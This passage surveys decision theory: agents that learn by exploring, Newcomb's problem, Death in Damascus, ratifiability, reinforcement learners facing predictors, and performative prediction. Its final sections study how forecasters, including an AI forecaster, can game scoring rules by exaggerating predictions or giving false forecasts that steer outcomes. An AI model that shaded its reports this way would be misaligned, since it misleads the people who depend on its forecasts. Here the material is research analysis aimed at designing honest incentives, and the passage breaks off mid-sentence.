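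Suppose the job pays 50 and the goods are worth another 20 to a thief. A normally honest agent gets the job. When it explores by stealing, it ends up with 70, because the interviewer couldn't foresee the theft or didn't think a rare lapse worth punishing. In the agent's experience, stealing brings 70 and honesty brings 50, so it learns to steal. The interviewer then sees this new habit in the agent's code and doesn't hire it, which leaves the agent with 0. Exploring honesty doesn't help the agent now, because the interviewer can't foresee an honest round any better than it could foresee a theft.

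Garrabrant builds a version of Newcomb's problem with the same trap. The agent keeps whichever bill it takes, and it also gets a much larger reward for being likely to take the $5, according to the probabilities in its own market. Let this reward be $100 multiplied by the probability of taking the $5, and let the agent explore as before:

| | Agent normally takes the $5 | Agent normally takes the $10 |
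|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the $5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Total if it takes the $5 this round | $104.50 | $5.50 |
| Total if it takes the $10 this round | $109.50 | $10.50 |

The market can't identify exploration rounds, so the reward doesn't change when the agent explores. In each column, taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and normally gets $10.50, although it would have gotten $104.50 if it habitually took the $5. For the same reason, such an agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it. Its random defections increase its reward without affecting what the opponent expects, so it learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

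Exploration can also make a good action look bad. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a version of Troll Bridge in which the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. An agent that starts out afraid of the bridge crosses only when exploring, so every crossing ends in an explosion. Its experience confirms the fear, although a deliberate crossing would be safe. An agent that starts out willing to cross does no better if it reasons logically, because it eventually finds a Löbian proof much like the one that defeats the chicken rule. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that a troll who punishes exploration can also fool learning agents that don't reason logically.

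### Exploring at an earlier stage

In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has less computing time than the agent but still predicts well, because it can recognise what kind of agent it faces. The agent has enough time to calculate the prediction before choosing, so it knows whether the million is in the opaque box. It then takes both boxes, since that brings $1,000 more either way. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000 despite its extra computing time.

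Ordinary exploration doesn't teach the agent to take one box, because the predictor can't predict when the agent will explore. If the box is full, an agent that randomly takes both gets $1,001,000.

*Predictable Exploration* suggests letting the agent explore in a way that others can foresee but it can't. The agent stops its logical inductor early and chooses using the rough beliefs it has at that point, with occasional exploration. Suppose the agent has time for a million steps of calculation and the predictor has time for 10,000, but the agent makes its choice after 100. By then, it can't calculate the prediction or foresee its own exploration. The predictor can repeat those 100 steps, so it knows when the agent will explore and what it will do. The opaque box is therefore full when the agent explores by taking one box and empty when it explores by taking both, so the agent learns to take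 one box.

An agent that always acted after 100 steps would waste most of its computing time. Demski therefore has the early stage choose a policy, which specifies how to respond to whatever the agent works out later. A policy is also safer than a fixed action in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that predictably cooperates encourages the other player to defect. With a policy, the agent could cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the other player cooperating.

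The results depend on when the early stage ends. If the agent chooses too soon, its beliefs are still unreasonable, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the prediction. Demski gives no principle for finding the right moment and calls the method "just a dirty trick". It also fails on Troll Bridge, however slowly the early stage grows from one round to the next.

Agents that rely on proofs may not be able to use the trick. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that uses a stronger theory than the agent's. To see the benefit of choosing early, the agent would have to prove that the predictor could still prove the agent's choice, and also that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The commenter thinks the agent is very unlikely to have both proofs available at the same stage, because of the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor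 can avoid this obstacle because it can learn to trust a stronger theory from that theory's record.

With early exploration, the agent also knows whether it is exploring by the time it finishes calculating, so some actions again have probability zero. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), by the LessWrong contributor Nisan, isolates this difficulty in a simple test. The agent receives an accurate prior, which assigns probabilities to everything in the problem, including its own actions, and an observation that can reveal whether it is about to explore. It must then predict what would result from each action. The environment usually carries out the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. An agent does well if it gets a high payoff and accurately predicts the result of the action that occurs.

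In one example, a coin toss decides whether $10 goes into a red envelope and $5 into a blue one, or the reverse. The agent sees a card that shows where the $10 is and whether this is an exploration round. If it ignores the card, it can value both envelopes from its prior, but it has to guess which one holds the $10. If it uses everything on the card, it may learn that the $10 is in the red envelope and that it isn't exploring. It is then certain to take the red envelope, so the value of taking the blue one is undefined.

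Nisan later found an agent that solves the test by using what the card reveals about the coin and ignoring what it reveals about exploration. The agent can then estimate the blue envelope's value from the exploration rounds in which the coin fell the same way. The two kinds of information aren't labelled on the card, so the agent separates them in the way that has the highest expected payoff under its prior. Nisan proved that this agent gets the highest payoff possible in the environment. With epsilon at 0.0001, its prediction for the action it takes is within 4% of the largest possible payoff at least 99% of the time. The proof covers only problems in which the payoff depends on the action and a hidden state such as the coin, so nothing in them can respond to the exploration itself. Nisan expects the agent to refuse to cross if the troll is added.

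### Whether exploration is a hack

In the discussion of Nisan's test, one reader calls exploration a hack, arguing that a good theory of choice shouldn't need forced mistakes. It should rely instead on the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. Another reader replies that almost all algorithms for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, rely on trying machines that look inferior. But a bandit problem has many rounds, so the agent can use later what it learns now. In a one-time choice, exploration only makes the values well defined.

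Demski and Garrabrant give the main defence of exploration for repeated choices. They argue that an agent that doesn't learn from exploration seems to have no guarantee of learning realistic counterfactuals. In the talk, Garrabrant agreed that the exploration rule is "awful" but thought it was the best available way to prevent spurious counterfactuals. People manage without trying everything because they assume that the world follows simple rules and extrapolate from them. A commenter on the talk points out that logic doesn't guarantee such rules, since the universe could reward you for diving into a sewer and you would never find out. An agent that doesn't assume simple rules has to accept some failures in order to learn.

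A less haphazard way of testing actions comes from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, who do not require an agent to act randomly. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's own estimates must not exceed, on average, the rewards it gets.
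- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit. Otherwise, the agent may reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times.

Suppose the agent always takes the $5 and expects $5, while one hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises $10. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and each test yields the promised $10. The agent can't keep rejecting it, so its estimates must eventually reach $10. Because its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must take the $10 in nearly every round. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless can't prevent this, whereas the rich trader in Garrabrant's market could. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build the agent by holding an auction in which the hypothesis that bids the highest promise controls the action, so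 a pessimistic hypothesis loses.

These agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A hypothesis that promises $1,001,000 for taking both boxes loses credibility when the agent tests it and receives only $1,000. But the proof assumes that taking one box always yields $1,000,000, even during tests, so it doesn't apply if the predictor can't foresee the tests, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. Exploration can also still be dangerous, because the agent has to test a disastrous action if a hypothesis keeps promising a high enough reward for it.

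## Choices that look worse once predicted

Some options get worse as the agent becomes surer of taking them, unlike a $10 bill, which is worth $10 whatever the agent expects to do. The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. They adapted a story that *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) dates to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

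In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead, using reliable predictions of where people will be. A person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in at the appointed time. The man knows this and has to decide whether to stay or go.

### Why neither city looks safe

Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Surviving is worth 1 to him and dying is worth 0. Let p be the probability he gives to going to Aleppo. Death will be in Aleppo if the man goes there and the prediction is right, or if he stays and the prediction is wrong:

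P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

CDT holds Death's location fixed while it compares the options. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth the probability that Death is in Damascus, and staying is worth the probability that Death is in Aleppo:

| Probability of going to Aleppo (p) | Value of Aleppo (0.9 − 0.8p) | Value of Damascus (0.1 + 0.8p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
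| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Whether the man is certain he will go to Aleppo or certain he will stay in Damascus, he should do the opposite. He can infer the prediction from his own intention, so nobody has to tell him.

When p is 1, EDT has no value for Damascus, because it would have to divide by zero. CDT still values Damascus at 0.9, but the probability it uses for Death's location comes from p. Raising p makes Aleppo worse and Damascus better, so this dependence on self-prediction can reverse the ranking of the options, which it does not do in Newcomb's problem. Denying that a deliberating person has a p, as Spohn and Levi do, would not help, because the man would then have no probability for Death's location, and CDT could not value either city.

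Under EDT, both cities have a value of 0.1 for any p between 0 and 1. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Death in Damascus* notes that an agent using EDT therefore goes wherever it would be more comfortable.

### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who developed a leading version of EDT, proposed a test for such decisions in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent certain of making it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, states this exactly. Let U(B | A) be the value CDT would give to option B if the agent learned that it was going to take option A. Then A is ratifiable if

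U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every option B.

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is certain of making it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because even an agent certain of taking one box would get $1,000 more by taking both. In Death in Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable. For an agent certain of going to Aleppo, the expected utility is 0.1 for going there and 0.9 for going to Damascus, and an agent certain of going to Damascus would likewise do better by going to Aleppo.

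Jeffrey wanted the test to give the causal answer to Newcomb's problem within his own theory, but the definition uses CDT's values on both sides of the comparison. Skyrms points out that the definition wouldn't make sense with EDT's values, because the EDT value of B is undefined for an agent certain of A.

Some philosophers hoped that EDT and CDT would at least agree by the time the agent acts. Skyrms proves that no reasonable model of deliberation can guarantee this, using the example of a nice demon that predicts the agent's choice perfectly. Act 1 pays 1 if the demon predicted it, Act 2 pays 2 if the demon predicted it, and an unpredicted act pays nothing. The agent starts out 90% confident that it will take Act 1:

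- CDT values Act 1 at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Act 2 at 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An agent using CDT therefore becomes surer of Act 1, and when it is certain, Act 2 is worth 0.
- EDT values Act 1 at 1 and Act 2 at 2 for as long as the agent has any doubt. Once the agent is certain of Act 1, the value of Act 2 is undefined.

Both acts are ratifiable. The agent using CDT gets 1 instead of 2 because it expected to take Act 1, and that expectation led it to do so.

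Skyrms also shows that an agent knows in advance that its choice will be ratifiable if it knows that it will receive some information, update its beliefs and take the best option by CDT's standard, and knows which option that would be for every piece of information it might receive. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is already certain of taking both boxes, so EDT's value for taking only one is undefined. In Death in Damascus, no choice is ratifiable, so nobody in the man's position can consistently know all of this about himself.

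According to Wolfgang Schwarz, a popular response in the early 1980s was to let CDT choose only among ratifiable options. This rule doesn't help when no option is ratifiable, and it can also require a terrible choice. In an example from Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria*, the god Dionysos has probably predicted which of three cities you will visit. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he waits there to drag you into an unpleasant revel. If he predicted Homs, he fills the other two cities with poison gas. Another god tortures anyone who comes to Homs.

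| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable. Someone sure of going there expects gas in the other cities, which is worse than the torture in Homs. Yet people who choose Homs can expect to lose 20, while people who choose Aleppo or Damascus can expect to lose about 1. Schwarz is tempted to call Homs a crazy choice but isn't sure, because one could defend it as two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by arguing that the gas is already in place and your choice can't remove it.

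### Deliberation that settles

Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which a person keeps raising the probability of whichever options look better than average, gives the man in Damascus a way to stop going back and forth. Suppose he starts with a probability of p = 0.2 of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so he raises p and keeps adjusting it until the two cities are worth the same, at p = 0.5.

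Whether he gets there depends on the size of his adjustments. Suppose that at each step he adds k times Aleppo's lead over Damascus, which is 0.8 − 1.6p:

| k | Successive values of p |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.44, 0.488, 0.498, … |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.68, 0.392, 0.565, … |
| 1.25 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, … |

The first two sequences approach 0.5, and the third swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Armendt notes that a man who adjusted p continuously would always reach the tie without overshooting it, and that one who adjusts in steps can ensure he reaches it by shrinking the steps suitably.

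In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) holds that rationality requires reaching this equilibrium, because a rational person should not foresee regretting a decision. In his example, taken from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance he is one, so CDT values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would press the button are psychopaths, so once he is sure he will press it, the value of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

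If s is the probability that Johnny is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 110s, which equals 0 when s is 1/11. Johnny is certain that if he doesn't press, he is not a psychopath, so s is 0.9 times the probability that he presses. His deliberation therefore settles when he thinks he is about 10% likely to press.

An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the rule for revising beliefs leaves unchanged. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the starting beliefs produce small changes in the revised ones. He holds that if there are several equilibria, an ideally rational person is in one with the highest utility. With the nice demon, that person would be certain of taking Act 2, whereas someone who started out 90% confident of Act 1 and followed Skyrms's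 process would end up with Act 1.

James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion from a rule about evidence. As Armendt describes it, before choosing, a person should use all the relevant information they can get without giving anything up. Each step of deliberation provides some by changing what the person expects to do, until they reach equilibrium and that expectation stops changing. Armendt thinks CDT doesn't need this rule, because at every moment it recommends whatever is best on the person's current beliefs. He also thinks a person with better uses for their time may reasonably act before reaching equilibrium.

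Egan considers cases like Johnny's counterexamples to CDT because pressing the button seems plainly irrational. Armendt replies that this intuition comes from stopping deliberation after one step. Someone who is now sure he won't press has reason to think he isn't a psychopath, which makes pressing look good again.

### From a belief to an act

At equilibrium, the man in Damascus gives each city a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0.5, but he still has to be in one of them tomorrow. Armendt advises him to just pick one. Arntzenius concedes that his theory evaluates a person's beliefs about their acts rather than the acts themselves, which he calls "odd, to say the least". He considers treating the probabilities as settings on a randomising device that acts for the person, but people rarely have such a device, and anyone who did would face a different decision with many more options.

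*Dicing with death* concludes that if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation must break the tie. Schwarz objects that a decision theory should work as instructions for building an ideal agent, so it should connect beliefs and desires to behaviour. If a theory specifies only what the agent should expect itself to do, the instructions are incomplete.

The gap matters more if Death can foresee how the tie will break. His predictions are right 90% of the time, so the man's chance of surviving is 0.1, even though CDT values each city at 0.5. The wiki's entry on the problem reports an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky raised with Joyce. Suppose that, as part of the same decision, someone offers the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium, CDT values the ticket at 0.5 × $11 = $5.50, so he buys it. If Death never makes mistakes, the man buys the ticket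 while certain that he will die.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's approach miscalculates expected utility in many such cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Schwarz sharpens the difficulty by supposing that Death always foresees the result of indecision but foresees a firm decision only 60% of the time. Remaining undecided then means certain death, while a firm decision gives a 40% chance of survival. Yet neither city is ratifiable, because someone who has decided on one will think the other offers a 60% chance of survival. Schwarz suggests that an unratifiable choice may be rational here, but doesn't settle on an answer.

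One possible fix is to list indecision as a third option with its own low value. A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that CDT would then contradict itself, because it would rule out the option of being undecided while its equilibrium was still an even split between the two cities, which is a state of indecision. Schwarz replies that indecision can be a solution without being an option, but that any theory allowing it must account for how much worse off the agent is when a predictor can foresee how the indecision ends.

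### Learning when the environment knows the policy

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, can have exact probabilities for its actions written into its program. It breaks ties by drawing a random number, and a predictor may know the probabilities but not the draw. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when rewards depend on their policies as well as their actions.

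In one example, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in its autonomous cars by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better. The company then makes all its cars careful. Other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them, so the cars' journeys take much longer than they did in the test.

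Bell and colleagues study *value-based* agents, which estimate the reward from every action in every situation, correct these estimates from experience and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Their main theorem concerns agents whose probability of taking the action they rate highest approaches 1, or whose remaining choices are between actions of nearly equal estimated value. If such an agent's policy settles and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise, some other action would earn more under the settled policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would start taking that action, so the policy would not have settled.

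Their version of Newcomb's problem shows what this costs. Let x be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box, which then holds 10, with probability x, and the transparent box always holds 5:

Taking one box: 10x

Taking both boxes: 10x + 5

Average reward of the policy: x(10x) + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But an agent following that policy would earn 15 if it took both boxes. An agent that keeps exploring discovers this, so it can never settle on the best policy. The only policy it can settle on is always taking both boxes, which earns 5. Garrabrant's exploring agent, which lost a large reward because it was likely to take the $5, had the same problem.

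The predictor in this version responds to the agent's probabilities of taking one box or both. If it foresaw the actual choice, even a random one, the agent would receive 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, and ordinary learning would lead it to take one. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities.

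An agent that stops exploring can settle on more policies. The actions it keeps taking must still earn equal rewards, but its estimates for other actions may be wrong. It could therefore keep taking one box because it never learned that taking both would earn 15. Even then, an agent can't always settle on the best policy. In another of their problems, action 1 always earns exactly 1 more than action 2, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mix. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 101/200. No value-based agent of the kind they study can settle there, because it would learn that action 1 earns more and take it more often.

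### Agents that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists if rewards and transitions between states depend continuously on the policy, though an agent may still fail to reach one. In their version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Always choosing the same city earns 0, and choosing each city half the time earns 5 on average. This even mix is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

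An agent using epsilon-exploration can't adopt this policy, because it always strongly favours the action it currently rates highest. It keeps switching between the cities forever. If it takes its favoured action with probability 0.99, it earns an average of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2, per round. Even if the agent spends half its time in each city overall, Death can predict its choice well in every round.

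A *softmax* agent can mix its actions more evenly. It takes each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, and a temperature setting determines how strongly it favours the better actions. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on an uneven version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, going there earns an average of 10 − 5x and going to Damascus earns an average of 10x, so the two are equal at x = 2/3. Going to Aleppo with that probability is also the best policy, with an average reward of 6.67.

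The experiment included at least 20,000 trials at each of many cooling speeds. Each trial tested whether, after 5,000 rounds, the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more, since an agent that always went there would earn only 5. The agents reliably learned the two-thirds mix if the temperature fell slowly enough, and failed more often if it fell quickly.

Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mix. A softmax agent close to that mix learns to move away from it, and they prove that its policy almost surely never settles. A more natural example may be rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. In five runs, a softmax agent's policy showed no sign of settling. In five more, an epsilon-exploring agent kept changing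 its favourite throw, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither agent settles in this game.

They don't conclude that value-based learning is useless in such environments. Most real situations depend only partly on the policy, and some agents learn to mix evenly in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. They also mention having the agent estimate the reward of whole policies instead of single actions, but leave open how practical this would be.

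### Choosing among whole policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent can consider a set of possible environments without giving each a probability. The agent has a list of policies, including randomised ones. It finds the lowest expected reward each policy could get in any environment in the set, then chooses the policy for which this is highest.

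Aryal and colleagues tested the method on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the policy and has accuracy α, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that it predicts one box exactly as often as the policy takes one box. Always taking one box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so the two are equal when α is 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which earns more in each case. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. They report that the same method finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus, where the agent has to randomise.

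The agent succeeds because it accounts for how its policy affects the prediction, which a value for a single action leaves out. Infra-Bayesianism's worst-case rule doesn't affect the result on Newcomb's problem, because Aryal and colleagues give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. That leaves only one environment to consider, so any agent that calculated the average reward of each policy would make the same choice.

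The worst-case rule does matter in a separate experiment with two slot machines, where the better machine may carry a small risk of losing 1,000. In one test, 99% of worlds had this trap, but an ordinary Bayesian agent assumed that only 1% did. Its median loss relative to the best policy was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds had the trap and the Bayesian agent knew it, the Bayesian agent lost 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6, because it kept avoiding a machine that was almost always safe. The agents had to learn which machine paid better, but the machines did not respond to their policies. Aryal and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agent can learn how a predictor responds to its policy, a response the value-based agents failed to take into account.

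## Predictions told to the agent

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus do not tell the agent their forecasts. A predictor could instead announce its forecast before the agent acts, and hearing it might change what the agent does. Let p be the announced probability that the agent will perform some act, and let f(p) be the probability that the agent performs it after hearing p. The announced forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

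### Forecasts that come true

Suppose f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. An agent would respond this way if it made three independent random draws, each favouring the act with probability p, and followed the majority. Setting f(p) equal to p and rearranging gives

p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0

The accurate forecasts are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. To see how they differ, suppose the predictor announces a forecast, observes how often agents of this kind perform the act, and announces that frequency next time:

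| First forecast | Later forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, … |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … |
| 0.6 | 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, … |

The slope of f is 1.5 at 1/2, so each round makes a small error there about 50% larger. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors almost disappear, and only these two points are stable.

An agent that always does the opposite of a definite forecast has f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so neither definite forecast can be accurate. An uncertain forecast still can be accurate, for example a forecast of 1/2 when the agent responds to a forecast of p by performing the act with probability 1 − p.

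In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the probability f(p) of an event varies continuously with the published forecast p, an accurate forecast always exists. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. This argument does not apply to an agent that performs the act exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, because f then drops from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2 without meeting the line.

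A predictor can partly avoid the problem caused by the jump by randomising. If it announces 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability, this agent acts half the time, which is close to both numbers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn random forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests, however abruptly people's responses change with the forecast. The choice of tests matters, because both numbers would be badly wrong if tested separately.

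Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass every such test and still be as uninformative as possible. For example, for the agent with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, a forecast p has an average squared error of 4p²(1 − p)² when acting is scored as 1 and not acting as 0. The forecast 1/2 is accurate, but its error of 0.25 is the largest of any forecast, while the forecasts 0 and 1 have no error.

### Steering by accurate forecasts

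A predictor with several accurate forecasts to choose from can decide what the agent does without ever being wrong. Suppose an agent choosing between the $5 and the $10 always does what it hears it will do. Both "you will take the $5" and "you will take the $10" are then accurate, and a predictor that wants to keep the $10 need only announce the first. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent's own pattern of responses determines which forecasts are available:

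| Agent's response | Accurate definite forecasts |
|---|---|
| Does what it hears it will do | "$5" and "$10" |
| Does the opposite | None |
| Takes the $10 whatever it hears | "$10" |

An agent that always takes the $10 will never hear "$5" from an accurate predictor, but its response to "$5" still matters because that response rules out the prediction. Vladimir Nesov makes a similar point about the chicken rule in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post. An agent that examines its own algorithm and finds that it takes the $5 doesn't know whether its situation is real or impossible, and it makes the situation impossible by taking the $10.

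People may change their behaviour merely because they believe a forecast exists. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four experiments with 1,305 participants. The main task was Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other, depending on what an AI system had supposedly predicted. In the first experiment, 41% took only one box, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents.

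In the last experiment, participants played five rounds and learned the prediction after each choice. The "AI" made the same prediction for a given participant every round, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could also explain much of the rise, because it came from the group for whom the system always predicted two boxes. Participants in that group got nothing when they took one box, so they had a good reason to switch to two.

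### Forecasters that learn from their effects

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

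The theory of performative prediction (2020) distinguishes two standards for a forecasting model. A model is *performatively stable* if, once people have responded to it, no other model would fit the resulting data better. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce. In the example above, all three accurate forecasts are performatively stable, even 1/2, although small errors grow from there. Only 0 and 1 are optimal. A forecaster can therefore reduce its error either by learning to fit the present data better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

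Companies often retrain a model on the data that followed its last release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which this process converges. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the training gradient responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that people's behaviour always changes by less than the forecast does. The agent with three accurate forecasts violates this condition when the forecast is near 1/2.

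### Whether scores reward honesty

A designer might hope to get accurate forecasts by paying for them. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief, provided the report can't affect the outcome. A standard example pays more for lower squared error. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what happens when the report does affect the outcome.

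Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, so that the only accurate forecast is 0.8:

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 | 0.8375 | 0.149 |

The forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing 0.95, although it knows that the true probability will then be 0.8375. Exaggerating makes the act more likely and therefore easier to predict. Near the accurate forecast, this gain is proportional to the exaggeration, while the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to its square, so a small exaggeration always improves the expected score.

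Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the true belief is the only best report, has this weakness for some response functions. For response functions drawn at random from a broad class, the best report strictly between the extremes is almost never accurate. They also limit how wrong it can be. Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p. If f and G change by at most L_f and L_G times the change in the forecast, and γ measures how strongly G curves, then for the best report p

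distance between p and f(p) ≤ L_f · L_G / γ

For squared error and two outcomes, a tighter bound holds the error to at most L_f times the forecast's distance from 1/2. In the example, that limit is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, exactly the gap between 0.95 and 0.8375.

If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rule makes the error as small as the designer likes. But such a rule is impractical because it must penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear response functions with five outcomes and found that the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution.

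Even if a scoring rule ensured accuracy, the forecaster could still prefer some accurate forecasts to others. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate if published. Squared error gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, 0.09, although they have very different consequences for the bank.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoid this in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the training instead. If each update treats the outcome probabilities as fixed, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. Repeatedly retraining this way leads to an accurate forecast under suitable conditions, and the starting point determines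 which accurate forecast it reaches.

### Forecasting each action separately

Someone choosing between two bills needs to know what each would bring, not which one they will take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasts conditional on the decision can be accurate where a single forecast can't. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if a forecaster gives many Covid cases a probability above 1/2, and there are many cases exactly when the government doesn't impose distancing. No single probability is accurate, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is accurate whatever the government does, because the forecast affects the cases only through the government's decision.

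Paying for such forecasts runs into the same difficulty as the bets on the untaken $10. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and a patient chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest adviser has an average squared error of 0.25. If the adviser instead says that the better treatment works for only 20%, the patient takes the worse one, and the adviser's accurate forecast of 25% has an error of only 0.1875. Nobody tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of problem in general, and offer two remedies:

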